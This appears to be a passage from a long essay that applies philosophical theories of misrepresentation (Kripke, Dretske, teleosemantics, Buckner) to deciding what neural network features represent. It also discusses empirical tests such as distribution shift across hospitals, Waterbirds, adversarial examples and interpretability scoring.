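Miller and Sultanescu object that Jones might mean something slightly different from addition and be getting it wrong. Kripke's example is "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If Jones means quaddition, answering "125" to 68 + 57 is a mistake, even though 125 is the sum. There are infinitely many such functions, and Warren's normal situations would have to rule out every one. It is hard to see how they could do so without stipulating that Jones means addition.

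One could reply that a fact about Jones may settle what Jones means without logically excluding the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* accept that this would answer a cruder form of the objection. Miller and Sultanescu say they are asking what grounds Warren has for claiming, without presupposing that Jones means addition, that his description of normal situations is adequate. Miller is therefore raising a worry about one proposal that is close to the general worry he rejected in 2003. The two positions are consistent, but every future proposal will face the same infinite set of alternatives, so it is doubtful that judging proposals case by case leaves much more hope than Boghossian did.

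Philosophers have not settled the matter. Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, argues that a theory about what people would do under certain conditions can accommodate exceptions such as intoxication and deviant theories. Boghossian (2015) weakens his earlier conclusion, arguing only that facts about content are either irreducible to physical facts or indeterminate. If there were no fact about whether the horse feature represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night", its 70 activations on cows at night would be neither errors nor successes, which would make the feature harder to assess.

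### When circularity harms an evaluator

An evaluator who writes "the animal stands side-on with all four legs visible" relies on her own concepts of animals and legs, and she relies on her concept of a horse when she sorts the photographs. This is harmless because using these concepts doesn't assume anything about what F represents. Similarly, a technician who tests a thermometer in boiling water has to know what boiling is, and this doesn't make the test any worse. Boghossian's circularity objection was to an explanation of meaning in general, which the evaluator isn't offering.

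Circularity returns if she uses F's responses to decide what belongs in C. Suppose F is active on 6 of 200 clear photographs of cows. She looks at the six, notices that these cows have rather long necks, and adds to C the condition that no animal's neck be unusually long for its species. F now makes no errors in C. The new condition mentions neither F nor meaning, so it would satisfy Fodor's rule about vocabulary, but it is still circular because she added it only because F responded to those cows. A rule about which words may appear in C can't prevent this, so she would also need a rule that C be written before she sees how F responds.

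Writing C early is not quite enough, since she may already have a guess about F's content and exclude whatever would count against it. She could ask a colleague with a rival guess to help write the list. If one of them suspects "horse" and the other suspects "large animal in a field", the first will want to keep photographs of cows in fields and the second will want horses in car parks, and both sets should be included. A condition that both accept, such as sharp focus, is unlikely to favour either guess. She could also check whether the same condition makes sense for other features. Sharp focus should also help with a feature for dogs or bicycles, whereas the condition about necks serves only to protect her guess about this feature.

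### Image classifiers and background beliefs

Boghossian's magpie argument depends on the possibility that two people see the same bird in the same light but think different things because their beliefs differ. A feed-forward image classifier, in which activity passes once from the pixels to the label, has nothing that could vary in this way. Its weights are fixed after training, and it keeps no memory of earlier photographs. The same pixels therefore always produce the same activity in F, so C does not need to exclude any hidden background.

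The weights do contain something a little like beliefs. If most horses in the training photographs stood in meadows, a meadow may raise F's activity, much as a person might expect to find horses there. But such an association can affect F only through what is in the picture, which the evaluator can see. She can require that the animal appear alone against a plain grey background. This excludes meadows, hurdles, riders and anything else that might surround the animal, including things she has never thought of, so it does not matter that a full list of them would be endless. Boghossian doubts that anyone could do the same for background beliefs, because finding and removing them requires knowing what they are about.

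The grey background may itself make F behave unusually, because a network trained on ordinary photographs has probably seen few animals cut out and pasted on grey. C also still allows many odd possibilities within the animal's outline, such as a pattern on a cow's coat that happens to activate F. The number of possible images is finite, so an ideally patient evaluator could check whether only horses activate F in C, but real evaluators can only check a sample.

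Sampling supports a weaker kind of certification. If the evaluator draws 3,000 photographs at random from those in C that contain no horse, and F is active on none of them, she can be 95 per cent confident that it is active on fewer than one in 1,000 of all such photographs. This falls short of the original formula, which requires that nothing but a horse ever activate F in C. It would be enough if she adopted Warren's requirement of an overwhelming majority, under which F could still represent horses even if a cow inexplicably activated it in one case out of 10,000. Her confidence extends only to the collection she samples from. If a kind of photograph is missing from that collection, a larger sample will not show whether F is active on it.

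### Language models and context

A language model has a much closer counterpart to background beliefs, because earlier text affects how it processes later text. Suppose a researcher finds a feature M that seems to represent magpies, and tests it on a sentence describing a black-and-white bird with yellow eyes, which is actually a currawong. If an earlier paragraph states that there are no currawongs in the district, M may well be active. It might also be active if the earlier text says that the Pope is always right about birds and that he has called this one a magpie. Almost any sentence could activate M, given enough suitable text before it, so Boghossian's argument applies to the model nearly as it does to a person.

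The researcher could require that no text precede the description, as the evaluator did with the grey background. This removes every misleading paragraph without anyone having to list or interpret them. It doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the training text seldom mentioned currawongs, the model may treat every black-and-white Australian bird as a magpie, whatever the prompt. Still, that tendency is the same in every test, like the image classifier's association between horses and meadows, and the researcher can look for it with plain descriptions of many birds.

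The main drawback of restricting C to isolated sentences is that people rarely use language models this way. A model that reads a long report or carries on a conversation has earlier text to draw on. A result for isolated sentences would not show whether M represents the same thing in the middle of a document. The researcher would have to assume that it does or include longer contexts in C.

If she admits them, she will want to exclude only those in which the model has picked up a misleading assumption. To identify such assumptions, she might look at the model's other features, perhaps one that seems to represent "there are no currawongs here". But she can rely on that feature only if she knows what it represents. Establishing that requires ideal conditions for the feature, and specifying them may require her to know about M. The circularity objection therefore arises again, even though she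 is not trying to reduce meaning to physics. She could try to assign contents to many features at once and choose the assignment that makes the best overall sense of them, much as Lewis proposed for mental states, but an error about one feature could then affect her conclusions about all the others.

She can partly avoid the circularity by asking the model. Before each test, she can copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy whether there are currawongs in the district, and leave out cases where it answers no. The answer's words have their ordinary public meanings, so she can understand them without first interpreting any feature. But she has to assume that the answer matches whatever is influencing M, and a model can answer correctly about currawongs while M responds to something else in the text.

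## The view that training fixes what a feature represents

An evaluator who chooses the ideal conditions herself may choose ones that suit her guess about the feature. The network's training provides conditions she doesn't have to choose, because its developers chose the photographs and labels before anyone asked what feature F represents. Under teleosemantics, a state's content comes from this kind of history. The state represents what it has the function of detecting, and most defenders take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

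In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Petersen explains the idea with an example associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but the noise did not help those ancestors survive, so it is not part of the heart's function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, so it is malfunctioning. In the same way, a state with the function of detecting horses malfunctions when a cow activates it.

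The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near, making them freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons spread. Fodor objected that selection would favour neurons for dog look-alikes just as strongly, because a rabbit that freezes at anything doglike also survives. Millikan and Karen Neander replied that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar answered that "predator" would then explain it better than "dog".

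Evolution is also too slow to account for most human concepts, such as those of skyscrapers and film stars. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that people can mistake a comet for a star, although telling them apart never mattered to anyone's survival. Dretske instead looked for the relevant history in individual learning, which is closer to what happens in a network.

### Dretske's learning period

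For Dretske, a signal carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse is exactly 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defends this standard with the example of a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red, so a probability of 0.94 is not enough. But by this standard information cannot be false, so a state that only carried information could never be wrong.

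Dretske's solution was to identify a state's content with the information it came to carry during learning. Suppose a teacher trains a learner, in good light, to tell real dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs until the learner's "dog" state responds only to real dogs. If a fox activates the state after training ends, the learner has made a mistake.

Fodor raised two objections to this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that learning has no clear end, since people go on refining their concepts all their lives. This is not much of a problem for an image classifier, because the training log records the last change to the weights, but it is harder to answer for language models, which developers often train in several stages. These models can also pick up a task from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) counts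 this as genuine, if temporary, learning. If that is right, every prompt may begin a new learning period.

The second objection concerns a fox that the learner meets just after training ends. The fox activates the "dog" state, and Dretske wants to call this an error. But the same fox would have activated the state if the teacher had shown it just before training ended. It therefore seems equally accurate to say that the learner acquired the concept "dog or fox" and is now applying it correctly.

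Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that learners almost never reach a probability of 1, even during training. If Dretske accepts a lower probability, too many contents qualify. A state that controls a bird's pecking may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which correlate to some extent with food.

### What training optimised a feature for

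Wentworth applies this view to the study of neural networks. If training optimised an activation to occur exactly when horses are present, the activation represents horses, even if training didn't fully succeed and some cows also produce it. Researchers who want to know what an activation represents therefore have to examine the training pressures as well as the finished network's responses. Wentworth doesn't necessarily endorse this approach, but values it because it addresses misrepresentation at all, which correlation-based methods do not.

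Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to fix what a network's features represent. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards a lower loss, a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels. They think this difference does not matter, because both processes establish a goal and a normal way of pursuing it. Networks suit the theory better than brains do in one respect, because training can adjust every weight in a network, whereas Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape the responses of individual neurons.

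The view also helps the evaluator specify C, because she can look up the conditions under which F's activity helped lower the loss. A star detector succeeded in training on photographs of dark skies, and a horse detector succeeded mostly in daylight, so she does not need to decide whether ideal conditions are bright or dark.

However, "what training optimised F for" has two readings, which can give different answers. Suppose that F adds to the "horse" score with a positive weight *v*. For each photograph, let *p* be the probability that the network assigns to "horse", and let *y* be 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it is not. With the usual loss for such classifiers, a small increase in F's activity changes the loss at the rate

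> *v*(*p* − *y*).

This is negative for every horse and positive for everything else, so whatever F responds to, more activity in F would always have helped on horses and hurt elsewhere. If F is a grass detector, training still favored activity on horses, so on this reading F represents horses and is wrong each time it responds to an empty meadow.

The other reading is based on the connections into F. Training changes each connection in proportion to the quantity above times the activity arriving through it. If most training horses stood in meadows, the connections that carry information about grass grew because that information helped lower the loss, so on this reading F represents grass.

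Philosophers disagree in a similar way about toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things because these are usually flies. Neander holds that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond to them. On most versions of Millikan's theory, content depends instead on what the systems that use the state need, which in the toad's case is food. For a simple classifier, the second kind of answer is too permissive, because it implies that every feature that raises the "horse" score represents horses. An evaluator can learn more about how F will behave by looking at its incoming connections, but this brings her closer to describing what F does, which Wentworth wanted to go beyond.

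### What the loss can and cannot separate

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 photographs in which a watermark usually accompanies the label "horse". A feature that follows only the watermark is wrong whenever the watermark and the label disagree. The table gives the feature's number of errors and the lowest average loss it can reach. The loss on a photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

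| Watermark agrees with the label | Errors in 10,000 | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 500 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.056 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In every row, a feature that follows the horse itself can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. At 95 per cent agreement, training therefore favours the horse over the watermark, so teleosemanticists have a reason to say that a feature that still follows the watermark is making errors. They have no such reason at 100 per cent agreement.

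Suppose F's score is *ah* + *bc*, where *h* is +1 if the photograph shows a horse and −1 if it doesn't, and *c* is +1 if it has the watermark and −1 if it doesn't. If the watermark always agrees with the label in the training photographs, *c* equals *h* and the score is (*a* + *b*)*h*. Only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so a horse detector with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 does as well as a watermark detector with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4. The two would differ only on later photographs where *c* and *h* differ. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, and F ends up relying equally on the horse and the watermark.

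At 95 per cent agreement, the first step of training still raises *b* nine-tenths as much as *a*. The 500 exceptions matter more as the network gets the other photographs right. In this model, *b* levels off at about 1.5 while *a* keeps growing. Training never removes the watermark's influence, but once *a* reaches 4, a watermarked boat scores −2.5 and F correctly classifies it as not a horse. Real networks may do worse, because a watermark is far easier to compute than the shape of a horse. If training stops early, F may still rely mainly on the watermark.

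The exceptions also have to be of the right kind. In PASCAL VOC, only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the watermark, so a feature that responded only to the watermark would have missed most horses. But a feature that responded to "horse shape or watermark" would have missed none. It would have given false alarms only on watermarked photographs without horses, so training could have penalised it only if the data included some.

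Buckner quotes the psychologist William James, who made a similar point about people in 1890. James doubted that we would tell coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Dretske thought that a state could still represent one property rather than the other. If all the spheres around a learner happen to be plastic, a neural state may depend on their being spherical and not on their being plastic. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how the state works, and a record of successful training on plastic spheres would look the same either way. An evaluator would have to try a wooden sphere or a plastic cube to find out which property the state depends on.

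Fodor's fox and the cows at night, which no training photograph showed, are both cases of complete agreement. A defender of the view could reply that if a photograph of a cow at night had appeared in the last hour of training, it would have activated F, but the label "cow" would have raised the loss and training would have begun to correct F. On this reply, what F represents depends on what training would have corrected, not on what would have activated F.

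The reply assumes that someone would have labelled the photograph "cow". Fodor suspected that the teacher's intentions decide this, and a theory that explains meaning in purely physical terms can't appeal to them. An evaluator can, and she can even read the instructions given to the labellers. But suppose that two companies train identical networks on the same photographs with the same labels, and none of the photographs were taken at night. One company tells its labellers to label only horses as "horse", and the other tells them to include anything that would pass for a horse in the dark. The finished networks have the same weights. It is hard to believe that F represents different things in the two networks because of an instruction that never affected a label, so the instructions are better evidence of what each company wanted than of what its feature represents.

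### Word embeddings and next-word prediction

The most detailed application of this view to a language system concerns word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, the algorithm is Word2Vec, from 2013, which is much simpler than a current language model. Word2Vec adjusts each word's numbers so that they help predict which words appear near it.

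In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, in which a state's content depends on how other parts of the system use it. Mallory concludes that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe how things are and direct what to do at the same time. On this account, embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding of "horse" represents facts about the word, not about the animal. If a collection of texts often described horses as having horns, an embedding that reflected this would be accurate. Mallory also separates the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so a direction within the embedding doesn't necessarily represent the same kind of fact.

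Petersen raises a related worry about language models. Training rewards them for predicting the next word. If a text is leading up to "the earth is flat", a model that writes those words seems to be right by the standard used in training, even though the sentence is false by people's standard.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting words. Keeping track of the physics helps a model predict a physics textbook, so training may select for that as well. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes on its internal activity, the researchers could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.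 A feature that represents "this square is black" can be wrong about the board even if the model goes on to predict a legal move, just as an animal can survive a missed heartbeat. The model's success at its overall task therefore does not show that all its features are correct.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* offers a different reply for models trained further on human ratings. People rank the model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness, and training rewards answers that they would rank highly. This is supposed to give the model the additional function of making true statements, so that a false statement is an error by the model's own standard. The watermark calculation counts against this. If raters can recognise a true answer 95 per cent of the time, a feature that follows the truth loses reward in the other 5 per cent of cases, while a feature that follows what raters accept does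 not. By the view's own reasoning, training has optimised for acceptance. The reply works better where raters can check the answers reliably, for example in simple arithmetic.

### Content that depends on future corrections

Buckner proposes that a representation's content depends on how future learning would revise it, rather than on past learning. On this theory, the content is the property that properly functioning error-correction would most likely lead the representation to indicate better in its environment, "if it is revised at all". Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past gives little reason to say that her concept excluded tigers. But she would almost certainly learn to exclude them, so on Buckner's theory her concept already meant "cat" and she had made a mistake.

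The learner has to detect its own errors. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and when it doesn't, they have evidence of a mistake without a teacher's help. Buckner contrasts this with frogs that snap at pellets as if they were flies and never learn to correct the mistake. Such frogs may have simpler contents, but they lack the kind that the theory describes.

The theory suggests experiments, and Buckner helped to carry out one with ravens. Researchers disagreed about whether ravens represent what another bird sees or only where its eyes are pointing. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to watch through a peephole as food was hidden, and then steal it. Later, when a peephole was open and the ravens heard recorded sounds of another bird, they hid their own food as cautiously as if they could see a bird watching. They couldn't have been following another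 bird's eyes, so the result favours the view that ravens represent seeing.

An evaluator could similarly train a copy of a classifier further and observe how F changes. If she labels the cows at night "cow", F will probably stop responding to them, and if she labels them "horse", it will probably continue. The outcome depends on her labels, which is why Buckner excludes learners that depend on a teacher's corrections. A model that predicts its own next input, as language models do in their first stage of training, fits the theory better. But Buckner assigns these contents to whole agents, not their parts, so applying the theory to a single feature extends it.

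Most networks in use have frozen weights. Buckner insists that a system which can't improve, even with strong evidence of its errors, has no content beyond what it can distinguish at its best. The words "if it is revised at all" therefore don't seem to cover frozen networks, even though the phrase concerns what learning would do. A frozen horse detector can't improve, so by the standard for frogs, F represents something like "horse-like shape", and the 70 activations on cows at night are not errors.

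One could avoid this result by counting the developer's retraining as part of the system. The same weights would then have one content on the developer's server and another in a farmer's camera that will never receive an update. Language models are an intermediate case because they can use a correction given earlier in a prompt. However, the correction may change the answer without changing F.

### Features with no history

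The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like the original, but neither evolution nor learning would have shaped its brain. Classical teleosemantics implies that its thoughts are about nothing, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes as arguably a bad result for the theory.

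Landau and Keren report a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but argues that it acquires them as it deals with its surroundings and feedback stabilises whatever works. On this version, any suitable learning process is enough, so networks need no evolutionary past. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that selection can fix a state's content only if something already uses the state in an organised way, so selection can't explain how representation first arises. An evaluator who examines a finished network can leave that question open. But the layers after F were also changing throughout training, and if they used F differently early on, she may have to decide which part of the history counts.

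Engineers can make features that training did not directly produce, by setting weights by hand or averaging the weights of two trained networks. A defender of the view could say that an averaged feature inherits its function from the features in the original networks, or that it gains one when engineers test the new network and keep it because it works. Both answers are reasonable, but they could imply different contents for the same feature.

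The farmer's night-time alarm would go off just as often whichever answer about what the feature represents was right, and even if the same weights had no history. A feature's history can help predict its responses to new photographs, but only because training shaped the weights. Developers also sometimes release a network's weights without its training data. An evaluator then cannot check how often a watermark agreed with the label, but she can still test the network on a watermarked photograph of a boat.

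## The view that distribution-shift tests can replace a specification

An evaluator can add a watermark to a photograph of a boat and see whether feature F becomes active. She doesn't need to know how training shaped F or which conditions are ideal for it. On the practical view, she doesn't need a specification of ideal conditions as long as she can vary the conditions and trust her labels.

Engineers test kitchen scales this way. They put known weights on a scale in a cold room, on a tilted table and with a nearly flat battery, and record the error in each reading. They don't first have to define the conditions under which a scale reads accurately. For F, the labels take the place of the known weights, so they must come from a source other than F, such as a farmer's record of which animals were in the field. The evaluator then compares descriptions of F, such as "horse" and "horse or cow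 at night", and keeps the one that still predicts F's activity as the conditions change.

This avoids some of the hardest decisions about C, the set of ideal conditions. She doesn't have to decide whether good light is ideal, or whether a saddled cow is a fair test, because she can include photographs with and without each condition and report the results separately. She only has to test the rival descriptions that somebody has a reason to take seriously, so she doesn't need an endless list of everything that might mislead F.

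The labels must also keep the same meaning throughout. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. If one farmer counts donkeys as horses and another doesn't, F's score will differ between the two farms even if F responds to the same kinds of animals on both.

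### Inputs on which the descriptions disagree

A test can distinguish between two descriptions only on inputs where their predictions differ. The table gives the predictions of three descriptions of F.

| Photograph | "Horse" | "Horse or cow at night" | "Watermark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day, with watermark | Active | Active | Active |
| Cow by day, no watermark | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
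| Horse by day, no watermark | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Boat by day, with watermark | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Cow at night, no watermark | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Even a million photographs of the kinds in the top two rows would not rule out any of the three descriptions. One photograph of a boat could count against "watermark" or against the other two, though the evaluator would want more than one because F may respond unreliably.

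Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, apply this principle to whole networks. Their example is a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary test photographs, it could be as accurate as a network that recognises the animals.

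To tell networks apart, they built images from random noise, adjusting the pixels until network A detected a 7 and network B detected a 3. They scored each image by the smallest of four numbers:

> *p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3), 1 − *p*B(7)

Here *p*A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if each network is confident that its own digit is present and the other's is absent. When the score is high, at least one network has failed to predict what a person sees in the image. Thirty people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and of the nine networks, the one that best predicted their judgements models how each digit is formed. In a later study of faces, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), one of six networks stood out as the most human-like on images chosen to make the networks disagree,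 but not on the other image sets.

An evaluator of F can replace the two networks with two descriptions. She can't compute the score for a description written in English, but she can often think of a photograph that fits one description but not the other. Three kinds of test supply many such photographs.

### X-rays from another hospital

The simplest test uses data from a new source. The evaluator freezes the network and compares its results on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data with its results on unseen images from the original hospital. The diagnosis stays the same, but the scanners, the patients and the frequency of the disease may all change at once.

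The best-known early example is the pneumonia test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The test used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

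The likely reason is that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network could easily have done something similar, since a second network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9 per cent of images from both. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Knowing the hospital was no help in Indiana, because every image there came from the same hospital network.

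Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent at each, the AUROC was 0.739 on test data from those two sources and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two sources and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original drop, which could have had many causes. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the Mount Sinai labels were more liberal, counting cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

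A drop in performance at a new hospital therefore shows that some difference between the hospitals matters, but not which one. A pass is evidence against reliance on cues found only at the first hospital, such as its metal tokens, but not against reliance on cues common to all hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network might detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network could pass at every hospital and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis because they have no tube yet.

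Recent results differ on how large the drop usually is. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested every trained network on all four. One, a DenseNet161 trained on NIH images, scored 0.921 on NIH images and 0.516 on images from Stanford, barely better than guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a DenseNet on NIH images, but its score fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 when they tested it on images from Stanford.

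For the Stanford data, Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports, whereas Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of several radiologists. But noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because a DenseNet161 trained at Stanford scored 0.848 against the same kind of extracted labels. The two studies also chose different diagnoses and different views of the chest. Until someone finds out which of these differences matters, it would be unwise to treat either figure as the typical drop in performance at a new hospital.

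Performance can also improve under distribution shift. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained scored 0.893 in Hanoi and 0.829 at NIH for the same diagnoses. They suggest that the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. If so, some of the network's apparent errors at NIH were errors in the labels.

The threshold needs separate attention. Chapagai and colleagues chose each threshold at NIH and left it unchanged. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the DenseNet detected 42.4 per cent of cases at NIH and 0.8 per cent at Stanford, but it still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82. An evaluator who recorded only whether the score crossed the threshold would conclude that the network had stopped responding to edema, when the main change was a downward shift in its scores. Local retraining can close much of the gap between hospitals, and *From Classification to Localization and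 Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that it did so in Thailand. The retrained network must then be tested separately.

### Birds on the wrong background

If the evaluator already suspects a particular cue, she can test it more directly by collecting images in which the cue points to the wrong label. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

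The test images fall into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, with each kind of bird split evenly between the two backgrounds. The evaluator computes the accuracy for each group and reports the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. She also reports an average that weights each group by its share of the training images. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses Waterbirds to illustrate a licensing test for AI developers, those shares are 73 per cent landbirds on land, 22 per cent waterbirds on water, 4 per cent landbirds on water and 1 per cent waterbirds on land.

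A classifier that used only the background would be right on the two common groups and wrong on the two rare ones, so its average accuracy would be 95 per cent and its worst-group accuracy zero. A classifier that ignored the background and correctly classified 90 per cent of the birds in every group would have a lower average accuracy but be much closer to what the evaluator wants.

Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent. Neither "waterbird" nor "water background" describes its output well, since a network that detected waterbirds would have a much higher worst-group accuracy and one that detected water backgrounds would score zero. When they stopped training after one pass through the images, the average was 93.8 per cent and the worst-group accuracy only 6.7 per cent, so "water background" was nearly right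 at that stage. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a watermark dominated a feature until training had run long enough for the rare exceptions to affect it.

The exceptions had a limited effect even after 300 passes. By then, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so training had almost no errors left to correct. But it still didn't reliably recognise new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to between 84.6 and 86.0 per cent by training on whichever group currently had the highest loss, a method called group DRO, and taking measures to stop the network from fitting the training images perfectly.

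Results have since improved on this benchmark, but less so elsewhere. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports about 92 per cent on Waterbirds for group DRO and another method that uses group labels. The same methods scored between 67 and 87 per cent on two other benchmarks. Networks not trained on Waterbirds can also rely on backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, had an average accuracy of 75.3 per cent without further training and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 per cent.

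The choice of training images matters, as well as the number of exceptions among them. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a network trained on a random selection of images had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent. Changing the proportions of the four groups raised this to 63.7 per cent, but keeping the new proportions and choosing the most difficult images lowered it to 52.2 per cent.

Low worst-group accuracy is good evidence that the background affects the output, because the test birds differ little between backgrounds. High worst-group accuracy counts against "water background" as a description, but it gives no information about cues that nobody varied, and it may not hold for other birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably when the mix of species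 in the rare groups changed.

### Images edited to activate the feature

The evaluator can make a photograph that fools F instead of waiting for one. She starts with a clear photograph of a cow that leaves F inactive. For each pixel, she calculates whether making it lighter or darker would raise F's activity, then changes every pixel very slightly in that direction. She repeats this until F becomes active or the changes reach a limit she set beforehand. If the limit keeps the changes too small for a person to notice, the photograph still shows a cow, in the same light and on the same background. The result is an adversarial example, which Golan and colleagues define as an image on which a network disagrees with whatever decides the true label.

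If F becomes active, the test counts against "horse", "horse or cow at night" and every other description that mentions only what people can see in the picture, because none of them predicted it. Golan and colleagues note that networks can use cues that are completely invisible to people, so the activation could be a mistake or a response to such a cue.

If F stays inactive, the evaluator has learned only that this search found nothing within this limit. A longer search or a different starting photograph might succeed. She can't simply raise the limit, because large enough changes may make the cow look like a horse, and F's response would then be correct.

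Passing this kind of test is still difficult, as Kramár and colleagues found with their Gemini probes in 2026. C excluded deliberately altered photographs, but on the practical view the evaluator includes them if they are likely to occur in use. They matter for a filter that people have a motive to defeat, but much less for a farmer's camera, which few people have a reason to fool.

### Scoring an internal feature

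The tests so far mostly concern a network's final output. For a feature inside the network, the evaluator can follow a similar procedure:

1. She chooses the feature and its threshold on ordinary photographs, and doesn't change either afterwards.
2. She collects shifted photographs and divides them into groups, such as horses by day, horses at night, cows by day and cows at night.
3. She runs them through the network and records whether F is active on each.
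4. For each description, she calculates how often F is right when it is active, and how often it is active when it should be.

She needs both rates. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If the description is "animal", the unit is right every time it is active, but it misses half the animals. If the description is "dog", the unit catches every dog, but one of its three activations is for a cat. Only "pet" gets full marks on both. (They call the first rate recall and the second precision, the reverse of the usual terms for detectors.)

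An overlap score combines the two rates. It is the number of inputs on which the unit is active and the description applies, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. The score is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making descriptions too narrow or too broad. Only five methods, including overlap, reliably gave the altered descriptions lower scores. The common practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly failed, because it can't reveal inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

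Features that look clear by that practice can fail to activate on many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Among 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

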